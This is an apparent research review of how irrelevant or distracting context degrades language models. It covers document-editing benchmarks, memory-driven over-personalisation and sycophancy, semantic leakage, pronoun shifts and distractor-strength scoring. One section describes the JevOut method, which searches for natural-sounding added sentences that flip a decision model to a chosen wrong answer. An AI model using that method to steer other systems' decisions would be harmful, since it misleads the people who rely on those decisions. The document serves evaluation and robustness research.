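If a document keeps a fraction $q$ of its score in every round trip, it keeps $q^{10}$ after ten. GPT 5.4's final score corresponds to $q \approx 0.967$ with the files and $q \approx 0.975$ without them. An extra loss of less than one percentage point per round trip therefore produces a gap of 6.3 points by the end.

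The actual scores do not follow this formula closely. After the first round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 with the files and 94.7 without. At those rates, it would have ended at about 56 and 58, a gap of only 2.4 points. For GPT 5.1, the same calculation gives a gap of 16 points, but the actual gap was 6.5 and was already nearly that large by the tenth interaction. Laban and colleagues write that the harm from distractors "compounds with interaction length", which is true in the sense that the gap widens, but the gap after one round trip is a poor guide to its final size.

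One reason is that earlier damage affects later steps. An entry lost in the second round trip is missing from all later ones, and its absence may also make a later instruction impossible to carry out. The judge placed 8% of the lowest-scoring steps in this category.

The decline is slower when a model repeats the same edits. In the smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 scored about 87 after 20 interactions when it repeated a single pair of edits, and about 67 when it alternated between different pairs. Each new kind of edit seems to introduce its own errors, whereas a model that repeats an edit settles into a cycle that does less further harm. The decline continued when Laban and colleagues extended the series to 100 interactions, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60.

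The averages also make the decline look smoother than it is, because many documents stay almost intact for several edits and then suddenly lose a lot. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points, and these failures account for at least 80% of every model's total loss. For GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 55.2% had at least one by the end.

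The distractors may therefore harm a minority of documents badly and leave the rest unaffected. If a critical failure lowers a document's score by 30 points, for example, one additional failure in every five documents would lower the average by 6 points, about the gap for GPT 5.4. Laban and colleagues do not report how often critical failures occur without the distractors, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a user who finds the first few edits flawless could easily stop checking too early.

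Laban told VentureBeat that, for retrieval-augmented generation, tests of a single step "systematically underestimate the harm of imprecise retrieval". The results for GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 support this well. The experiment compared including all the distractor files with including none, so it did not test VentureBeat's further claim that the damage grows as more are added.

### What removing the files leaves open

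Removing the distractors also removes more than half of the context, so the models might have done better simply because they had less text to process. Separating the effect of length from that of content would require replacing the distractors with the same amount of unrelated text.

In another experiment, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 edit documents of different sizes in five fields, with no distractors. The score after 20 interactions was 91.4 for documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for documents of 10,000. That drop of about 31 points is roughly five times the drop that a similar quantity of unneeded files caused for the same model in the main test. The comparison is rough, because the fields differ and a longer document gives the model more to rewrite as well as more to read. Still, it suggests that text the model has to rewrite lowers the score much more than text it only has to ignore.

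The score also doesn't reveal whether material from the distractors entered the documents. Laban and colleagues did divide the damage into deletion and corruption, using 38 fields in which a document consists of countable elements, such as the payments in a ledger. If the original has $n_{\text{ref}}$ elements, the edited version has $n_{\text{gen}}$, and $s$ is here the reconstruction score between 0 and 1, then

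$$c = \min\!\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - c, \qquad \text{corruption} = c - s.$$

Suppose a ledger starts with 100 payments, comes back with 95 and scores 0.80. Deletion then accounts for 0.05 of the lost score and corruption for the other 0.15. For the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, deletion made up 70 to 73% of the damage. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet it was only 22 to 27%, so most of their damage was content that was present but wrong. Corruption is harder for a user to notice than deletion because the document doesn't get visibly shorter.

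A payment copied from another file and a wrong amount would both count as corruption. If the model dropped five payments and added five from elsewhere, the formula would record no deletion because the number of payments would stay the same. In a separate analysis, the researchers sorted failures under eleven labels, including truncation, invented content, duplicated content and mathematical errors, but none of the labels identifies material from a distractor. A fairly simple way to look for such material would be to search the edited documents for names and figures that appear only in the distractors.

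The result still counts as over-reliance, but it may be a different problem from the one in the student's essay, where the model moved the point about insurance from the notes into the text. The other files could damage the ledger simply by making the model copy less accurately.

### Agents that could leave the files unopened

In the tests so far, the models received the full text of every file and wrote out the edited document themselves. Laban and colleagues also ran the four GPT models as agents, with tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python scripts. The agents saw only a list of filenames at first and had to open a file to read it, so they could leave the distractors unopened.

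The models left most of the distractor files unopened. GPT 4.1 opened 7% of them, GPT 5.4 16%, GPT 5.2 18% and GPT 5.1 22%. Yet all four models scored lower with tools than without.

| Model | Without tools, after 20 | With tools, after 20 | Distractor files opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 16% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 18% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 22% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 7% |

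GPT 4.1 opened the fewest distractors and lost the most from using tools, so reading the wrong files cannot be the main reason for the lower scores. Tool use had other drawbacks, as the agents made about 8 to 12 calls per task and processed two to five times as many input tokens as models without tools. They also kept rewriting whole files. GPT 4.1 used only the file-writing tool for 75% of its edits and only code for 10%, while GPT 5.4 split its edits almost evenly between the two. Laban and colleagues report no agent runs without distractors, so the results do not show how much the few opened files contributed to the lower scores.

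In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison doubts that this was a fair test of tools, because reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Willison is partly right, since the agents had no tool for changing one passage in place, which is how the models in Revise's proofreading benchmark make their corrections. But the agents could have written a Python script to do it, and often did not. Laban explains in VentureBeat that the models cannot reliably write programs for so many kinds of file, so they rewrite everything instead. Laban recommends narrow tools built for a field, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

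### Microsoft's clarification and newer models

Laban, Schnabel and Neville work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft later responded to discussion of their paper. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long series of edits with little human checking, and says that it does not measure overall capability, task success or user satisfaction. Strong models lost roughly 19 to 34% over 20 interactions, but less than 1% on average in Python. Microsoft adds that the test's simple tools do not represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software.

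These are fair limits on the headline figures, and the paper states several of them. But the clarification does not discuss the distractors or give measurements of how much the commercial safeguards help. A check that compared the ledger's entries before and after each edit would probably catch many missing payments, whatever caused the loss.

Published DELEGATE-52 scores appear to cover only the original 19 models, which date from March 2026 or earlier. Scores rose quickly before then, from 14.7 after 20 interactions for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 sixteen months later. Laban told VentureBeat that models will soon reach the top of the scale if this progress continues, and models released since March may already be much closer to it.

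*DocOps* (July 2026), another benchmark, tested agents on 210 tasks using documents in their native file formats. Agents performed substantially worse when they had to keep track of changes over many steps or preserve a document's structure. These results concern the difficulty of the edits and do not isolate the effect of unneeded files.

Better editing may not reduce the damage from unneeded files at the same rate. After 20 interactions with the files present, GPT 5.4 scored 22 points higher than GPT 4.1, but the files lowered its score by more than twice as many points as they lowered GPT 4.1's.

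## Does unneeded context also change judgments and personalised replies?

Unneeded context changes judgments and personalised replies as well as edited documents. Chatbots with stored memories can bring a user's hobbies into unrelated answers, and one added sentence can make a model pick a different pronoun or a wrong answer. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task, but the pattern it describes fits the student essays less well than one might expect.

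### Memories in unrelated replies

In January 2026 Google launched a beta version of Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini chatbot draw on a user's Google apps. In the announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google warned of "over-personalization", where "the model makes connections between unrelated topics". In one example from *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in chatbots, a user who once nearly drowned and now fears deep water asks about documentaries on deep-sea exploration. A brief mention of the fear might be considerate, but the models talked about the phobia instead of recommending documentaries.

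In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) used 1,700 questions to measure over-personalisation, which they divide into irrelevance, sycophancy (deferring to the user at the expense of accuracy or objectivity) and repetition. The memories come from LoCoMo, a public dataset of long conversations between pairs of people. They treated one speaker in each pair as the user and the other as the assistant.

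| Type | Questions | What the memories contain | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, unrelated | 318 | Cooking and kitchen tools | How HTTP differs from HTTPS |
| Irrelevance, baiting | 100 | A job in software | What to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew |
| Sycophancy, facts | 100 | A job at an electric car company | Whether everyone should switch, since electric cars never cause emissions |
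| Sycophancy, values | 100 | A preference for efficiency | Whether strict automation is always best |
| Sycophancy, memories | 200 | Nothing about studying abroad | Whether the model remembers the user's studies in Germany |
| Repetition | 882 | Working from home | Several separate questions about staying productive |

The irrelevance questions fit the definition of over-reliance best, because a correct answer about HTTP is the same whether or not the user is a cook. The question about Germany is different, because a model needs its memories to answer it. Tips for working at home could also reasonably reflect what the user has said about doing so.

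For irrelevance and sycophancy, a language model scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no over-personalisation. For repetition, Hu and colleagues compared the embeddings $\mathbf{e}_i$ of a model's $N$ replies to related questions:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

The score falls as the replies become more alike. The published scores are percentages.

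Hu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, without memories and with up to five memory systems. The simplest system retrieved past messages. The others, such as Mem0, MemU and MemOS, also extract, summarise or organise what the user has said. Every system lowered every model's overall score, and the more elaborate systems usually lowered it further than simple retrieval did. On the unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memories, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU.

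Hu and colleagues report overall drops of 26.2% to 61.1%. The upper figure, for Qwen3-235B with MemOS, is probably too high. It relies on a reported average of 31.6, but the component scores average 37.1 when combined in the way that reproduces the model's score without memories. With an average of 37.1, the drop would be about 54%, which is still large.

The drops don't measure how often over-personalisation happens in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues generated 10,000 candidate questions and had people compare a reply written with memories to one written without. They kept a question only if the reviewers judged the reply with memories inappropriate by comparison, so some drop was almost guaranteed. Researchers can still use the benchmark to compare memory systems and remedies.

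The prompt also told the model to act as the user's friend and, "when relevant", to use the user's memories and personality to make the reply "personalized and engaging". A model that mentions cooking in an answer about HTTP could be taking this instruction too far, although Hu and colleagues call their prompts neutral. In one of their examples, a user named Caroline asks for budgeting strategies that anyone could adopt. The context contains pages of memories about adoption, painting and the colour purple, then tells the model not to violate any of the user's preferences and to explain briefly how the answer avoids doing so, so part of the fault lies with whoever wrote the memory software.

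### Retrieval, attention and a filter

The memory systems usually supplied memories even when none were relevant. Most of the memories retrieved for the unrelated questions had low similarity to the question, but similarity was high for the baiting questions, around 80% on average for MemU. A stricter similarity threshold would therefore let the memories for baiting questions through, and it might block useful ones elsewhere.

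Hu and colleagues also measured how strongly the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, drew on different parts of the context. After adjusting for length, they found that the memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, a result they call "memory hijacking". The ratio alone does not prove that attention caused the bad replies. A model can attend strongly to a passage but copy little from it that affects the answer, and later computation can cancel what it does copy. Testing for causation would require changing the attention while leaving the memories in place.

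Their remedy, Self-ReCheck, removes memories before the model writes its reply. For a question $q$ and retrieved memories $\mathcal{M}$, a language model $f_\theta$ judges each memory separately and keeps only those that would help:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \{\, m_i \in \mathcal{M} \mid f_\theta(q, m_i) = 1 \,\}$$

Removing memories improved Qwen3-8B's over-personalisation scores by 29% on average. Scores on LoCoMo's own questions, which test whether a model can recall what the user said, rose by 3%. The model also paid less attention to memories, but it had fewer of them to attend to. The improvement is good evidence that the removed memories had been doing harm, whatever the mechanism.

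Hu and colleagues tried five other methods with GPT-4o-mini. The best one for Mem0, which gives the model worked examples of discarding irrelevant memories, raised the overall score from 46.3 to 66.4. The score with no memories was 83.1. Most of the gain came from the irrelevance questions. On questions about things the user had never said, the score rose only from 22.2 to 27.0, which makes sense because discarding irrelevant memories does not teach a model to respond that it has no record. With simple retrieval, the same method added only 1.5 points overall.

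Newer models still over-personalise. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested models on three tasks that penalise over-personalisation. GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% when it received the user's history as one long text and 71.0% when it received stored memories instead. Deleting sensitive events from the long text raised GPT-5.5's score by 5.6 points and Gemini-3.5-Flash's by 2.0. This comparison is more direct than an attention score because the researchers changed the context and measured the replies.

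Users may also differ in how much personal detail they find excessive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore describes collecting users' preferences between replies that use memories in different ways, rather than deciding in advance when personalisation is welcome. This seems sensible for restaurant recommendations, but much less necessary for questions about HTTP.

### Semantic leakage

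Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) described a simpler version of this effect before memory features became common. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, they called it "semantic leakage" when irrelevant information in a prompt shows up in a model's output. They compared how models completed sentences such as "His favorite food is" with and without an earlier sentence introducing an unrelated concept, and found significant leakage in all 13 models they tested. For example, if the earlier sentence is about liking koalas, an answer involving eucalyptus would suggest leakage.

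Leakage does not require the model to draw conclusions about the person it is describing, though it might reasonably do so when told that he likes koalas. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested this with 246 pairs of a concept and a sentence to complete. In one version, Henry likes koalas and the model completes a sentence about Henry's favourite food. In another, Henry likes koalas but the sentence is about Michael. Leakage persisted in the second version, even though the koala detail describes a different person.

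Leakage is not always an error, because some questions, such as what Michael's favourite food is, have no correct answer. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) notes that leakage could even be seen as helping to keep a text coherent. Smilga expected small models to leak less, since they might not have learned the associations. According to the summary in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), larger models did leak more. If so, greater capability won't necessarily remove the problem.

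### A pronoun for someone else

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier sentence changes a model's choice of pronoun when it should not. The model had to fill the blank in sentences like "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair" with a masculine or feminine pronoun. The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown. In some runs, the model first saw a sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer when "her" or "his" car will be ready. That pronoun refers to the customer, so it gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

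The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 360 such sentences, presenting each one alone, after a feminine pronoun, after a masculine one, and after two unrelated sentences without pronouns. In all five models, a feminine pronoun for one person made the model more likely to use one for the other. The masculine pronoun usually had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Unrelated sentences also shifted the choices, but by less than the pronouns did in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The extra sentence alone therefore doesn't explain most of the change.

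When the sentences stood alone, four of the five models made choices that correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role seems. Most of these correlations disappeared when the earlier sentence was included, and its pronoun usually predicted the choice better than the stereotype did. A company that tested a model for gender bias with isolated sentences could therefore get results that do not hold in a longer conversation.

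The simplest explanation is that the models repeat the last pronoun they saw. Kumar and colleagues checked this with a method called Contextuality-by-Default, which tests whether the relations between answers still depend on the context after accounting for changes in how often each answer occurs. Some dependence remained in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, so repetition does not fully explain the results. However, the test's results can be unstable. For GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of pairs showed this dependence when the prompt listed the masculine option first, but only 3% did when it listed the feminine option first.

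Neither pronoun is wrong for the mechanic, so the evidence of over-reliance is the change in how often a model chooses each one. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the models with people, who might also favour the pronoun they had just read when filling in the same blanks.

### Decisions with a right answer

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested decision models on questions that do have correct answers. These models return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing a reply. Software can use them to choose an agent's next tool, for instance. One target was Jev, a commercial decision model. The others were an open imitation of it, a small model called Von, and an ordinary Qwen model that scored the options directly.

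For each question that a system answered correctly, the researchers picked the most probable wrong option as a target. A second language model then wrote background sentences to add to the question, and a separate run of that model rejected any that sounded unnatural or changed the right answer. The search ran for up to 64 attempts and built on any addition that raised the target's probability. On one question about climate ethics, Jev gave the correct option a probability of 0.97. With an added sentence about consequences for later generations, it gave the targeted wrong option 0.54.

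| System | One neutral sentence | One sentence aimed at the target | Search of up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.2% | 16.9% | 61.4% |
| OpenSourceJev | 6.4% | 16.2% | 72.6% |
| Von | 7.6% | 21.6% | 73.2% |
| Plain Qwen | 8.4% | 18.6% | 64.9% |

The percentages are shares of initially correct decisions that changed to the chosen wrong option. Each of these changes is a prediction flip, an answer that changes when context is added. The last column shows how often someone deliberately looking for a harmful sentence can find one. The first column is a much better guide for a user whose notes happen to contain irrelevant background, though it may be slightly low because it leaves out changes to other wrong options.

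Some decisions are also much easier to change than others. If each targeted sentence had the same 16.9% chance of changing any Jev decision, 64 independent attempts would change virtually all of them. When Xu and colleagues made up to 64 independent attempts per decision, only 48.0% changed. The full search changed 45.5% of even those decisions to which Jev had originally assigned a probability of at least 0.9.

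Three annotators judged 250 of the successful additions without knowing which option was the target. By majority vote, 91.6% sounded natural, preserved the right answer and contained no decisive evidence for a different one. Most of the flips are therefore real errors. But at least three of the four systems are very small (Von has 395 million parameters, and the two Qwen-based systems have 1.7 billion each), so the rates may not apply to large chatbots.

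### When the model should answer from its own knowledge

Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied the task. For questions with more than one defensible answer, they first identified the answer each model consistently treated as correct. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with this answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one. One question was about the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village in India. A model that answers "fishing" might receive a passage about residents who work in IT, medicine and engineering.

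In the knowledge-free task, the model copies the sentence that answers the question from the passage, even if it would answer differently without the passage. In the second task, it answers a multiple-choice question using only the passage. In the third, it must ignore the passage and answer from what it learned in training, which makes the passage an extra document. In two more tasks, the model must give both answers where sources disagree. The table shows the five open models' results on the first and third tasks.

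| Model | Copying, passage agrees | Copying, plausible conflict | Own knowledge, passage agrees | Own knowledge, plausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 77.3 | 62.6 | 18.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54.4 | 66.2 | 55.7 | 11.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67.4 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 82.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 25.7 |

Copying scores measure overlap with an acceptable sentence, while the other scores are percentages of correct answers, so scores can only be compared within a task. A plausible conflict made little difference to copying, except that OLMo2-7B improved, but it sharply reduced accuracy when the model was supposed to ignore the passage. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. It was much better at ignoring a claim that looked false, scoring 71.8% with an implausible passage.

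These drops probably overstate the harm of adding a passage, because Sun and colleagues did not test the questions without one. They compared against scores with an agreeing passage, which contains the expected answer and may have raised those scores. The wording of the instructions does not explain the drop, though. Even with the most forceful instructions, Mistral-7B scored 55.1% with an agreeing passage and 23.1% with a plausible conflicting one.

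Repeating a passage also changed the models' answers. When a model was supposed to report the answers from two conflicting passages, Sun and colleagues repeated the one that contradicted its belief. The share of errors in which the model gave only that passage's answer rose from 23.1% to 48.1%, although there were fewer errors overall. Repetition helped when the model was supposed to rely on the passage, but they conclude that it can hurt when the model should rely on its own knowledge. In the latter case, adding an explanation of why the passage was right reduced accuracy more than repetition did, from 25.7% to 4.1% for Qwen2.5-14B.

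Models also make the opposite mistake. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the passage. This can distort automated grading. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, marked an answer about treating toothache at home incorrect because it included dangerous advice, even though the answer's main claim matched the answer key.

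### Whether this explains the grammar edits

Attaching feedback roughly tripled the shift in meaning from grammar edits for two of the models in the essay experiment. One might not expect this if conflicting context barely affects tasks that need few facts. Sun and colleagues mention grammar correction as a task that may need little context, and correcting "nobody know" takes knowledge of English but no facts about self-driving cars.

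The two results are compatible because the copying task contains no extra document. The passage is the text the model has to copy from, so it corresponds to the student's essay, not the attached feedback. The result is only weak evidence that a model can reproduce a claim it disagrees with, which is useful in a proofreader. The five open models exactly matched an acceptable sentence less than 2% of the time, and the overlap score, like the word counts used on the essays, can miss a reversed claim.

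The grammar edit with expert feedback is closer to the task in which the model had to ignore the passage. In both, the context contained material that could easily go into the output, and the instruction did not reliably keep it out. The amount of factual knowledge a task needs may therefore matter less than whether the extra document contains something the model could write. A passage about jobs in Kodimunai contains an answer to the question, and an expert's comments provide new sentences for the essay. A grammar edit also leaves far more room to add sentences than an instruction to copy one sentence does.

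This explanation is speculative. To test whether factual content alone can have the same effect, one could give a model an essay along with a plausible opposing article that contains no advice, and ask it only to correct the essay's grammar.

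## Which irrelevant documents mislead a model most?

Irrelevant documents mislead models most when they seem to answer the question. Passages that only share its subject usually do less harm, and meaningless filler often does almost none. This evidence comes from question answering, where researchers know the right answer and can add anything from random text to passages that nearly answer the question. The evidence applies only partly to editing, because a grammar correction has no competing answer for the model to choose.

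### Early tests

In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on factual statements with one word blanked out. To mislead it, they added a passage from a different statement of the same kind. For example, a statement about one person's birthplace might come with a passage about where somebody else was born. BERT's accuracy fell by 0.5 points, from 30.5% to 30.0%, when a special marker separated the passage from the statement. It fell by 12.4 points when the two ran together as one text.

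The researchers suspect that the marker helped because BERT's training had included judging whether one passage follows another. BERT classified only 10 to 14% of the misleading passages as continuations of the statement. This check worked less well on passages another language model had written about the right subject. BERT classified at least 95% of those as continuations, and its accuracy fell to 29.0%.

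Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, and the model has to work out what she spends in a year. The correct answer is $48, for six bars. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With this sentence included, OpenAI's Codex model multiplied the price by 12 and answered $96. When a different prompt made it split the problem into parts, it applied the 10 months to Maria's soap and answered $960.

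Codex, reasoning step by step, solved 95% of the 100 original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added irrelevant sentence. Accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off-topic, such as a remark about someone's shoe size, and 63.1% when it fitted the story. Mentioning a character from the problem lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and using a number of similar size to the others lowered it by about 4. For only 6% of the problems did Codex solve every version that the researchers tried. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

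A sentence can fit the story of a word problem without looking like part of the calculation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated these properties using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They paired each misleading clause with a filler clause that had the same length and numbers but suggested no calculation. In 346 cases, the model solved the problem with the filler and failed with the misleading clause, so neither the extra length nor the stray numbers can explain these failures. The count is not an error rate, because they collected these cases to study what goes wrong inside the model.

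### How recent models do

The best recent models are hard to distract with irrelevant statements in a logic problem. *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of generated logic problems, adds as many as 20 rules that don't affect the answer.

| Model | Accuracy with no distractor rules | Accuracy with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
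| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |

Reasoning before answering seems to help a great deal, since GPT-5.4 lost less than 2 points with it and more than 13 without it. The researchers also tested Qwen3-32B, the least robust model in the study, on problems they had lengthened without adding distractor rules. It scored 75.7%, close to its 76.7% on the original problems, so the content of the distractor rules mattered more than their length.

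Size and reasoning training do not guarantee this robustness. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open models performed well with 32 irrelevant rules, and gpt-oss:20b made no errors even with 128. But the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64 rules.

Irrelevant context seems to do more harm when questions are about obscure facts. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) measures how often it flips a correct answer about a public company to a wrong one. In one group of questions about founding years, GPT-5 answered about 58% correctly without context, and adding irrelevant context made about half of those answers wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share of correct answers that flipped ranged from 15% to 66% across three groups. The models' confidence in many of these facts was already low, which probably made their answers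 easier to change.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of distractor across 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. The ordinary averages fall less, from 80.2 to 57.0, but rank the distractors in the same order.

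Resemblance to the question is a useful but imperfect guide to how much a document harms a model's answers. On one retrieval dataset, a random document cut DeepSeek-R1's score from 70.0 to 41.0, while a document written as a distractor cut it only to 63.3.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned the distinction between harmless and misleading passages into a score. They give a model a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, and ask it to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

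$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - p_{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model abstains with probability 0.9, the score is 0.1. The calculation takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't write an answer. A separate model first removes any passage that contains or implies the right answer, since the model would then be right not to abstain.

The score measures how easily a model mistakes a passage for one that answers the question. It does not compare the model's answers with and without the passage, which the definition of over-reliance requires. To test whether the score predicts a loss of accuracy, Amiraz and colleagues placed irrelevant passages beside one that contained the answer. Passages scoring below 0.2 lowered the accuracy of seven open models by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while those scoring above 0.8 lowered it by about 6 to 11 points. Even Llama-3.3-70B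 lost 5.9 points with the higher-scoring passages.

To find strong distractors, the researchers combined several methods. They took the highest-ranked irrelevant passages from an ordinary search, with and without a second model that reorders the results. They also altered the search to favour passages related to the question but not to its answer. A search of this kind compares embeddings, so they subtracted the answer's embedding from the question's:

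$$E_{\text{skewed}}(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer $a$. Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage:

- one on a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own
- one that gives a different answer in a hypothetical situation
- one that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it
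- one that offers a wrong answer as a mere possibility

No single method supplied the most distracting passage for every question. Ordinary search with reordered results did so on 52% of questions, counting ties. Passages that denied a wrong answer were the most distracting, or tied, on 27.2%, passages that stated one tentatively on 24.3%, and generated passages on a related topic on 12.4%, the lowest share.

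Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". A passage in the context made it clear that the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. When a second passage described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, the model gave that film as its answer. When the second passage was about other Willie Nelson songs in films, the model answered correctly. Both distractors were about the right singer and about films, but only the first supplied a wrong answer to this question.

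The irrelevant passages that search tools rank highest tend to be the most distracting, and reordering the top results makes those passages even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction depends largely on the passage, not the model. The correlations between models' scores, which range from 0.47 to 0.76, only partly support this.

The researchers then trained two small Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. One training set used ordinary search results, another used reordered results, and a third used the strongest distractors from all the methods. On WebQA, which was not used in training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 41.9% before training, 42.1% after training on ordinary results and 49.7% after training on strong distractors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training on strong distractors had a smaller advantage over the alternatives, and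 training on reordered results worked slightly better on one dataset.

Most of the gain came from questions for which none of the five passages contained the answer, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. On such questions from the dataset used in training, the larger model's score rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. When a passage did contain the answer, the larger model did slightly worse after training on strong distractors than after training on search results. By design, half the examples in the third training set had only distractors, so practice at answering without a helpful passage may explain some of the improvement.

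### Why the first few distractors do the most harm

Search results usually contain a mixture of misleading and harmless passages. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied this mixture while keeping the context length fixed. Each context held one passage with the answer, and passages of about 100 to 150 tokens filled the rest. The misleading passages, called hard distractors, came from Wikipedia and were matched to the question by a keyword search, excluding any that contained the answer. The harmless passages were either random Wikipedia text or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky.

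The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with contexts of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | All filler | All random | 10% hard, 90% filler | All hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 30.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% |

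The first 10% of hard distractors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 14.5 points, and the remaining 90% lowered it by only 10.5 more. The first tenth caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline. (The paper's text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, whose own share was 63%.) The pattern can disappear in short contexts. At 4,000 tokens, the first 10% did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy.

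Gao and colleagues explain the curve by the way attention heads divide their attention. A head gives each earlier token a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in shares. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the distractors is hard. The share left for the passage with the answer is then

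$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)a + pb + c},$$

where $a$ is the weight that the distractors would have if all were easy, $b$ the weight if all were hard, and $c$ the weight of the instructions and question, all relative to the answer passage. Since $b$ is much larger than $a$, the denominator grows steadily as $p$ rises. But adding a fixed amount to a small denominator lowers the fraction much more than adding it to a large one.

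In their example, 100 distractors compete with one answer passage. The answer passage has a score of 9, each hard distractor 8 and each easy one 1. If the answer passage has weight 1, a hard distractor has weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ and an easy one $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$. Ignoring the instructions, the shares are

$$\alpha(0) = \frac{1}{1 + 100e^{-8}} \approx 0.97$$

$$\alpha(0.1) = \frac{1}{1 + 10e^{-1} + 90e^{-8}} \approx 0.21$$

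$$\alpha(1) = \frac{1}{1 + 100e^{-1}} \approx 0.03$$

The first hard distractor reduces attention by about 25 percentage points, the first ten reduce it by 76 in total, and the next 90 reduce it by only 19 more.

Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B support the assumption behind the example. In the heads that retrieve information, hard distractors scored 5.83 higher on average than easy ones, so one hard token received about as much attention as 340 easy ones. At that rate, hard distractors in a context with 10% hard distractors would receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

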